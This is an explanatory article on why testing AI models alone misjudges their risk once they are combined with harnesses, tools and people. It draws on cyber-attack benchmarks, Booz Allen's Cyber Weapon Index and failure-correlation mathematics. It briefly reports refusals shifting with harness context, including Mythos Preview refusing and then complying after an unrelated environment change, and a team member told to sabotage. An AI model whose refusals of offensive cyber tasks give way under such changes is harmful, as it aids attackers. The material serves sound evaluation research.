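# Why testing an AI model alone misjudges the risk of the model combined with tools and people

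## What a capability test of a model alone measures

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by scoring it on a series of tasks. Companies and governments use the scores to judge how much harm someone could do with the model. But many of the tests cover the model by itself or in one fixed software setup, and people often use it with other tools and people. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) compared 18 models as autonomous hackers. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th when it worked without supporting software. When the US consulting firm connected the same model to software that supplied tools, memory and feedback, its performance "rivaled" that of Claude Mythos, the leader.

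A model is the trained AI system itself, which takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or try again after a failure. Other software has to read the model's output, carry out any command in it, return the result as new text and call the model again. This software is called the harness, though many researchers call it a "scaffold". A standalone score comes from testing a model with no harness or a minimal one, and without specialist tools or human help. A combined score comes from testing the model with a specified harness, tool or person.

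### From a score to a decision

Developers of the strongest models set capability thresholds in advance and commit to strengthening safeguards or holding back a release when a model reaches one. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If the score behind such a decision is wrong, the safeguards come too late, or they restrict a model that did not need them.

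Governments run their own tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings days before the company planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own machines. The two agencies had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack once.

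UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and it starts with access to the network. These conditions are needed because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had included a path for the attacker to find.

Estimating risk from a test score therefore requires a threat model, which is a stated account of who could cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. A survey of testing tools by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door. If the testers have the wrong tools, they fail and the bank is falsely reassured.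 Testing a model alone can give the same false reassurance when the threat is a criminal group with its own programmers.

### One test, followed through

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, into a working attack. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the repair that the browser's developers later made, and it must attack the unrepaired version.

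The harness sends the model these instructions. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request inside a sealed-off computer and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next step. CAISI calls this kind of test, where a model uses tools in a feedback loop over many turns, an agent evaluation. The model in this test has six tools, which let it fetch its instructions, run a command, list files, read files, write files, and submit an attempt for grading. The run ends after 300 turns.

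A grading program then runs each submission against an untouched copy of the software and checks it for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The model can submit any number of times and keeps credit for every milestone it reaches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a rebuilt version of the test and scored each model by the percentage of available milestones it reached. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

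Lee and Brumley call this arrangement the bare model and separate it from runs with coaching or the vendor's own harness. Yet the "bare" model has a command line, a debugger, the full source code and a grader that confirms every partial success. These are all design choices, as is limiting each run by turns. A spending cap would have penalised models whose providers charge more, and a time limit would have penalised those with slow servers; under another benchmark's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. CAISI also switched off the developers' outer safeguards when it ran the American models, to measure the most they could do, although the public gets those models with the safeguards on.

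Other testers have counted different things as part of "the model". Booz Allen gave each model an attacker's computer and let it type commands one at a time, with no list of tools to choose from. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) pairs each model with its vendor's harness where one exists, adds common attack tools with instructions for using them, and allows 150 or 500 steps depending on the task. Two models without a vendor harness ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its Claude models.

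Plain question-and-answer tests involve choices too. For the mathematics questions in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used a prompt recommended by the model's developer that only specifies the answer format. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. There is no neutral way to test a model, and testing "the model alone" always relies on a convention about which parts of the setup to include.

Raising the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model may read and write improves its score much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in one simple harness, using increasing token budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. On FrontierMath,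 a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points, though this result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Letting models submit more than one answer to Humanity's Last Exam raised their scores by 9 points without feedback and by 25 when the harness marked each answer right or wrong. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but few people with a hard scientific question have an answer key. Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because one correct submission counted as success. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, the models solved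 less on most of the benchmarks.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recounts how researchers at Transluce raised performance on a security test by 10% just by installing software packages that the default harness lacked. Testers can also take elicitation too far by adjusting their prompts until they fit the particular questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, therefore recommends tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out how the testers did their elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

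### Why evaluators still test models alone

Evaluators test a model alone mainly so that they can compare it with other models. To tell which of two models is stronger, they have to keep everything else the same, and Booz Allen left out the supporting software to isolate what it called native capability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use that model reached 62.2%. The paper used both kinds of score. Scores from the simple harness were comparable across models but conservative. The best public scores were closer to what people could achieve in practice, but almost every one came from a different harness, so a rise from one model to the next could be due to the model or the harness.

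A comparison can still be unfair when every model uses the same harness, because a prompt may work well for one model and badly for another. NAAIMES therefore calls for identical scoring in every case but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Cost also limits testing. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a single run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with five attempts each would cost $5,000 for one model in one setup, and testing ten models in four harnesses would cost $200,000, not counting specialist tools or human participants. Tighter token limits save money but can hide a danger. UK AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a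 threshold that matters for risk.

Simple tests are also easier to repeat. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every piece of software in their test so that others could rebuild it years later. Human volunteers can't repeat a test under the same conditions, because they learn from the first attempt, and a commercial harness may change with every update. Guidance for evaluators has started with the tests that are easiest to repeat. The NAAIMES guide concentrates on automatically graded tests. It leaves to other documents both agent evaluations and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. It also warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

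There is also a more practical reason to test the model alone. A developer has to decide on a release before outsiders have built most of the harnesses and products that will surround the model, so it has the standalone score but lacks most of the combined scores. Booz Allen kept the bare setup when it extended its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) to 30 models in October, even though it had shown how badly its ranking could mislead.

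### What the score has to predict

People combine models with a harness, existing tools and their own skill, which differ in what they can do without the model. A harness alone does almost nothing. An existing tool is software that does useful work by itself, such as a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail, or a static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it. People can also make some progress unaided, and a chemist can make more than a school-leaver. What the tools or people achieve without the model is the baseline. Anyone who leaves it out may credit the model with bugs that the fuzzer would have found anyway.

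The question is when a standalone score predicts the combined score with a particular harness, tool or person, and when it is too low or too high. A standalone score may predict how models rank, how high they score, or both. If a harness lifted every model by the same amount, the standalone ranking would still be right, but every standalone score would be too low. That wouldn't matter to someone choosing the strongest model, but it would mislead someone checking whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In the Booz Allen case, the standalone tests got both the ranking and the scores wrong.

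Standalone scores understate a model's ability when the test withholds something the model needs to use it, such as time, a software package or a record of what it has already tried. The structure of the task can also make scores misleading. UK AISI points out that even its expert-level hacking puzzles test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. A model might manage every step but lose track of its progress between them. The puzzle scores would then overstate how well the model alone could carry out a real attack, and a harness that keeps track of progress could make up much of the difference.

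Testing a model alone can also overestimate how well the whole system will perform, though this error gets less attention in discussions of risk. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once developers embed it in a product with its own data, filters and long conversations. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue more generally that the parts of an AI system can amplify, dampen or cancel out one another's effects, so testing each part separately is not enough to establish how the whole will behave.

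Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes how two 2024 models performed on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, when testers gave them better tools than a basic command line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both started at 17.5%. With the better tools, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to between 10 and 15%. Claude gained one task and GPT-4o lost one to three, which is too few to say much about either model, but their identical standalone scores did not indicate which way each would move.

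## How a combination can outperform its parts

How much a model adds to a tool or a person depends on how they work together. They may search separately and pool what they find, carry out different steps of one job, or have one propose answers while the other checks them. The way to calculate the gain differs in each case, and so does the kind of model that helps most. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate these differences.

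### Pooling what each part finds

Suppose a static analyser and a model both search a program for faults, and someone merges the two lists. If the tool finds a faults and the model finds b, then

faults on the merged list = a + b − overlap,

where the overlap is the number of faults that both of them found.

In a constructed example, a program has 100 faults and a tool finds 40 of them. Model A finds 45, but 38 of those are already on the tool's list, so the two together find 47. Model B finds only 20, but just 2 of those are on the tool's list, so Model B and the tool together find 58. Model A finds more faults alone, but someone who already has the tool would find 7 more faults by adding Model A and 18 more by adding Model B.

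Only the 60 faults that the tool misses matter to its owner. Testing on those 60 instead of all 100 would have ranked the two models correctly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a similar result for two models that share a fixed number of attempts. Giving some of the attempts to the second model helps exactly when it does better than the first on the tasks that the first keeps failing.

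### Completing a chain of steps

Many jobs succeed only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of their separate chances:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In a hypothetical job with five steps, a model completes the third step only 5% of the time and each of the other four 90% of the time. It finishes the whole job in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.3% of its runs. A tool that raises the third step's success rate to 90% raises the overall rate to 59%, while making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 5%.

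The scoring method can hide this jump. If the testers gave credit for each step separately, the model's average score would rise from 73% to 90%, which looks like an ordinary improvement even though the chance of finishing the job has risen 18-fold.

Chains with two weak steps are even easier to misjudge. Suppose the third and fourth steps each succeed 10% of the time, and one aid raises the third to 90% while another does the same for the fourth. The model finishes 0.7% of its runs with no aid, 6.6% with either aid and 59% with both. Testers who tried the aids one at a time might drop both because neither seemed to help much.

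### Proposing and checking

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if something else recognises its right answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker picks out any success, then

P(success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time, and the checker will identify it. Without the checker, the 60 attempts would still produce about three right answers, but nobody could tell which they were, so an answer picked at random would be right only 5% of the time. Perfect checkers exist in some fields. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of software that verifies formal mathematical proofs.

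The formula overestimates success when tasks differ in difficulty. An average of 5% could come from one task in ten that the model solves half the time and nine that it never solves. Sixty attempts would then solve 10% of the tasks instead of the 95% the formula predicts. In a real case that Iyengar gives, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% success within ten attempts if the problems were all equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

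Checkers also make mistakes. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that for a single task

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, the share of accepted answers that are right, so that share is a ceiling on their product. In the 5% example, wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, so a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones lets through almost as many wrong answers as right ones, and the ceiling is 51%. If the checker accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, the ceiling rises to 84%.

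*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that models eventually produced at least one right answer to almost every mathematics problem, but that methods of choosing among the answers, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving before 100 attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer on 98% of problems, but its most common answer was right on about 43%.

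Extra attempts can even make results worse when wrong answers are harmful. Stroebl and colleagues had models write 200 programs for each of a set of simple coding tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the task's standard tests, and used a larger hidden set of tests to check whether it worked. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes the standard tests is more likely to be wrong. When accepting a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even with free computing.

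They also found that a weak model can't match a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted programs are.

A checker's error rate also depends on which model's work it checks. Using the same coding tasks, Iyengar calculates that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more reliable overall, because it wrote far fewer wrong ones. But anyone who switches models has to measure the checker's error rate again.

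### Marginal contribution and interaction

Two quantities describe what a combination gains. The marginal contribution of the model is the combined score minus the baseline, here the tool's own score. The interaction is the part of the combined result that the separate effects do not add up to. Writing Y for the score in each setup,

marginal contribution = Y(both) − Y(tool)

interaction = Y(both) − Y(model) − Y(tool) + Y(neither).

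Calculating the interaction requires four measurements: one with both parts, one with each part alone, and one with neither. The values for the constructed examples follow, in percent or percentage points.

| Example | Neither | Tool alone | Model alone | Both | Model's marginal contribution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, Model A | 0 | 40 | 45 | 47 | +7 | −38 |
| Pooling, Model B | 0 | 40 | 20 | 58 | +18 | −2 |
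| Five-step chain | 0 | 0 | 3 | 59 | +59 | +56 |
| 60 attempts, perfect checker | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 | +95 | +90 |

Pooling can never give a positive interaction. The pair finds a + b − overlap, so subtracting a and b leaves minus the overlap, which is at most zero. This is still true if some faults would be found without either the model or the tool, but the overlap then excludes those faults. A positive interaction in a real test is therefore evidence that the parts did more than pool their results. One of them probably supplied something the other needed.

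A combination can still be useful when its interaction is negative. Model B's interaction is −2, but the model still finds 18 faults that the tool missed. The marginal contribution is the number to use when deciding whether to add the model, and the interaction helps explain where the gain came from.

Measuring how much each part adds to the other doesn't give a fair way to divide the credit between them. In the five-step chain, adding the model to the tool raises the score by 59 points, and adding the tool to the model raises it by 56. Together, these gains are almost twice the combined score. With Model A, the corresponding gains are 7 faults and 2 faults, which leaves out the other 38 faults that either part would have found alone.

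The interaction also depends on whether success rates are compared by ratio or by subtraction. In the chain with two weak steps, each aid multiplies the success rate by nine, whether or not the other is present, so comparing ratios shows no interaction, while subtracting percentages shows one of 47 points. Subtraction suits a risk estimate better, because the expected number of successful attacks depends on the actual success rate. But it can mislead on easy tests. If a model scores 80% alone and a tool 70%, the pair can't score more than 100%, so the interaction can't be higher than −50 points even if the two work together perfectly.

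### Why separately built systems fail together

The size of the overlap between the faults each part misses matters a great deal, and a simple way to estimate it is to assume that the misses are independent. If a tool misses 60% of faults and a model misses 55%, independence implies that both miss the same 33%. Engineers hoped for roughly independent failures in the 1970s and 1980s, when they began to use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same safety-critical program and the versions vote.

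Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the assumption fails even if the teams never communicate. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose version would fail on x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that the program will meet,

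P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose half of all inputs cause 40% of versions to fail and the other half cause 60% to fail. A single version fails half the time, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, which is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6². The gap grows quickly as the classes' failure rates move apart. If 10% of versions fail on the easy class and 90% on the hard one, a single version still fails half the time, but two fail together 41% of the time. One version's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other failed too.

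This matters most when people want very high reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which a single version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and the goal was a failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would have been enough. When some inputs were harder than others, to the degree Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the vote needed seventeen versions.

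In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers each write a version of the same missile-defence program, then ran every version on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But groups of three versions, with their outputs combined by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

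AI-written programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using various models, harnesses and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have fallen below one if the failures had been independent.

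Different models also get stuck on the same problems. In Iyengar's mathematics data, splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B would have added 5 percentage points if the models' failures were independent, but it added 1.6. Models that check answers share mistakes too. When eight language models judged answers to another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one barely helped on those problems, but it added up to 4.8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

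A model that checks work by models like itself may be especially prone to failing on the same cases they do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that test it, which can share blind spots because they have learned the same idea of what is difficult. It proposes measuring a coincident-failure ratio on cases with known flaws. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

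### How different methods can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version came from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates of the two methods on each input, then

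P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative when one method tends to succeed where the other fails. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that, with the same two classes of input, a version made by method A fails on 40% of the first class and 60% of the second, and a version made by method B does the reverse. Each still fails half the time, but both fail on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of inputs, just under the 25% expected if their failures were independent. If the rates are 10% and 90% instead, both fail on only 9% of inputs, compared with 41% for two versions made by the same method.

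The same rule applies to the pooled fault-finders. Model A and the tool both miss 53 of the 100 faults, compared with 33 expected if their failures were independent, so they tend to miss the same faults. Model B and the tool both miss 42, compared with an expected 48, so Model B is complementary to the tool, meaning that it tends to find faults the tool misses.

A laboratory experiment found real cases of this. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from computer science students who had searched two railway signalling programs for faults. Each program contained eight known faults. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated how many faults various pairs would miss:

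| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A pair made up of one code reader and one tester did best on both programs, even though code readers were better than testers on average. On the second program, the pair also missed fewer faults than it would have if their misses had been independent. This was largely because code readers and testers tended to miss different kinds of fault. Code readers missed 70% of the faults involving the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%. For the other faults, code readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

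These class averages alone predicted that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of faults over both programs together, close to the 18.9% from the fault-by-fault data. They underestimated the share missed by two code readers, predicting 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because some faults within each class were harder than others. An evaluator with only a rough breakdown of what a model and a tool miss can therefore learn something useful from it, but should expect it to hide some of their shared failures.

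If a second method is poor enough, it will fail on many of the inputs that defeat the first, however different the two are, and two versions from the better method will do better than one version from each. But in their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre but very different methods can make a better pair than the two best methods available. They conclude that engineers have to measure how much the failures overlap and can't infer it from how different the methods look.

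### When combining makes things worse

Merging two lists of faults also merges their false alarms. Suppose that in the earlier example the tool reports 10 false alarms along with its 40 real faults, and a reviewer has time to check 100 reports. The reviewer can check all 50 and find every real fault among them. Adding model B raises the number of real faults to 58 but also adds 500 false alarms. If the reviewer now checks 100 of the 568 reports at random, they will find about 10 real faults. They could avoid this drop by checking the tool's reports first, but they would then have time for only 50 of the reports the model added.

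Combining a strong test with a weaker one can produce more errors than using the strong test alone. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example with identity checks. The strong test makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases and the weak one once in 100, both when accepting impostors and when rejecting genuine users. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If people may enter by passing either test, the total rises to 1,100, almost all of them impostors who got in. If people must pass both, the total is also 1,100, but almost all are genuine users turned away. Adding the weak test helps only if someone first adjusts it to make fewer of the kind of error that the combination increases.

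Voting makes failure more likely when most versions are wrong. On inputs where 60% of versions fail, a single version has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three has a 65% chance, and a majority of five has a 68% chance. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a few such inputs can make a system less reliable as it gains versions.

Programs with different weaknesses can also do worse in a majority vote than any one of them does alone. Suppose three programs are each tested on the same 100 inputs and each fails on two: the first on inputs 1 and 2, the second on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. Two of the three programs are wrong on each of these inputs, so the vote fails on three inputs, while each program alone fails on only two. But at least one program is right on every input, so a system that could recognise and use a right answer would not fail on any of them.

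Discussion doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put language models of unequal ability into teams of four, let them discuss each question for four rounds and then took a majority vote. On five sets of questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, because the models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Human teams in earlier studies usually matched their expert once they knew who it was. The models' tendency to compromise also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

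A checker can also reject good work. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repaired software and a language model that judged its repairs. When the agent had one attempt at each problem, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting only the repairs that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be right solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no others to submit. The judge became useful when there were more attempts to choose from. Iyengar's method for planning such systems left the judge out when the agent had one attempt, used it leniently with two, and made it stricter from four onwards.

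## How a harness changes what a model can do

A harness does almost nothing by itself, so any gain from adding one comes from helping the model use abilities it already has. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides this support into six jobs. A harness controls what the model observes, selects the text for each call, runs the loop of repeated calls, carries out the model's actions, stores the results and checks them.

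A harness can help a lot when a model fails because it lost track of its work, but it can do little when the model didn't understand the problem.

### What each part repairs

Tools let a model find out what a program does instead of guessing. In *Mythos*, a post for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that a model without tools won't get far in finding flaws or working out how malicious software behaves. But the model still needs the judgement to use a tool at the right moment and to interpret its output.

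Memory helps with long jobs. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search more than fifty collections of its own code for flaws. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent can usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line program before the window fills. The software then condenses the conversation, which may discard earlier findings. A harness can save those findings in a file outside the conversation and give them back to the model later. But it can save only what the model noticed, and it saves the model's mistakes too.

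Running code can help a model correct some of those mistakes. Mythos Preview writes code to trigger a suspected flaw, runs it, and revises its analysis if the program doesn't behave as expected. This works only if the model runs a test. Booz Allen describes a leading model that correctly analysed the faulty part of a program but then dismissed it as safe, so nothing prompted it to run a test that might have proved it wrong.

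Retries repair occasional failures if something can recognise a success, but they do little for tasks that the model almost never solves.

Planning keeps the model focused. Cloudflare got better results when it asked the model to look for one kind of flaw in one function, and described the surrounding system, than when it asked the model to look for flaws in general. Its harness therefore first has an agent map the code and list narrow tasks. It later sends agents back to areas they touched but didn't cover properly, because the model tends to drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked.

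A system with a plan still needs to know where the flaw is. *Ulysses* (2026) tested a specialised harness on 25 web applications with known flaws. The system produced working attacks on 4 applications when it had to locate the flaw itself, and on 10 when the researchers told it where to look. Even with that help, it failed on the other 15. Flaws that required a login or several steps remained difficult.

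Dividing the work among several agents lets each one work on a narrower question. Cloudflare runs about fifty agents at once to search for faults, and gives each finding to a separate agent that tries to disprove it. This checking agent has different instructions and can't submit findings of its own. Cloudflare also got better answers by asking separately whether some code was faulty and whether an outsider could reach the fault.

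But a team of agents can't supply an ability that none of them has. Other leading models that Cloudflare ran in the same harness found many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but stopped before combining them into a working attack. This is good evidence that the model still matters when the harness is strong. However, Cloudflare gives no counts, and the comparison may have favoured Mythos Preview because the engineers had used it to adapt the harness to that model's strengths.

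A harness can also lose what the model finds. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) identifies 13 ways that flaws drop out of the results across 12 bug-finding harnesses, sometimes without any warning to the user. The researchers, who maintain two of the harnesses, showed that someone could deliberately hide a flaw from several harnesses at once. Harnesses also contain ordinary programming errors. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) selected only 100 functions from each agent harness and used automatically generated tests to find 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. A low score for a model and harness together may therefore reflect a fault in the harness and hide what the model can do.

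### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen made a much larger claim for harnesses in September 2026, when it published its Cyber Weapon Index. The index is the average of two scores:

index = (vulnerability research + intrusion) / 2.

The vulnerability research score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, which is machine code without the readable source. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw, and the other uses a large real-world software library with a genuine flaw that nobody had seen before.

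The intrusion score measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on a company-style network, from scouting it to taking administrator control. Each model attempted the attack both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen awarded points based on network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model couldn't earn points by falsely reporting success.

These are some of the results for models without a harness:

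| Model | Vulnerability research | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining login details |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Getting in |
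| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Four of the 18 models took full control of the network at least once, yet Booz Allen says only Mythos can carry out a complete attack. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, infers that a model has to succeed reliably to get full marks. Sanabria also points out that Booz Allen gives no costs, although a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars might be enough to deter attackers. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but Sanabria assumes that no security controls or staff were working to stop the attacks.

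### Did the harness make Sonnet as good as Mythos?

Booz Allen claims in a single sentence that "Claude Sonnet" rivalled Mythos when paired with an attack harness. Sonnet 5 is the only Sonnet model in the rankings. Booz Allen doesn't give a score for the combination, the number of runs or a description of the harness. There are good reasons not to publish an attack harness, but publishing the score and the number of runs wouldn't help an attacker.

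The Next Web wrote that the harness had closed "a gap of 67 points", which would put Sonnet level with Mythos on 80. That number doesn't appear in Booz Allen's report, and the index formula makes a score of 80 hard to reach. If the harness raised Sonnet's intrusion score from 27 to Mythos's 86 but left its vulnerability research score at 0, Sonnet's index would be 43, which would put it fourth. To reach 80, Sonnet would also need a vulnerability research score of 74, and no model except Mythos scored above 43 in that category.

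The claim is more believable if it concerns only the intrusion test. Elsewhere in the report, Booz Allen writes that most models stalled just short of taking over the network and that "relatively simple supporting software" closed this gap for less capable models. An intrusion is a chain of steps, so helping a model with the few it does badly can greatly raise its chance of finishing. Many of the steps use well-known methods, and a harness that keeps a model on task could plausibly help it get much further.

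Booz Allen does not report how often the harnessed Sonnet succeeded, only that it repeated each of its standalone tests. A system that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all of three attempts, so even a perfect record would mean little without the number of runs. UK AISI, by contrast, reports how many attempts and tokens it gave each model on its simulated company network.

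Part of the gain could also have come from fewer refusals. In Booz Allen's tests, a general OpenAI model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Cloudflare saw Mythos Preview refuse to examine a project and then agree after an unrelated change to the project's environment. A harness changes a model's instructions and context, so it can change whether the model attempts a task. Booz Allen doesn't report how often Sonnet refused when it worked alone. An attacker would benefit from the gain whatever its source, but better safeguards in the model might prevent the part that came from fewer refusals.

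The vulnerability research results suggest a limit to what simple software can add. Booz Allen reports that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, but only Anthropic's leading models spotted the genuine one, and only Mythos could exploit it. A harness can prompt a model to check every component, but it can't easily make the model recognize why a safe-looking component is dangerous. Booz Allen doesn't claim that its harness gave Sonnet this skill.

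These results need some caution too. Booz Allen writes that all nine "frontier API models" scored zero on the genuine flaw, which is consistent with Mythos's success only if Mythos wasn't one of the nine. Eight of the 18 models, including Sonnet 5, also have a vulnerability research score of 0, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on the planted flaw.

Booz Allen (2026) has a commercial interest in the argument as well. The press release for the report also announced the launch of Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI systems. This is a reason to want the missing numbers before relying on the claim about Sonnet, though it doesn't make the claim false.

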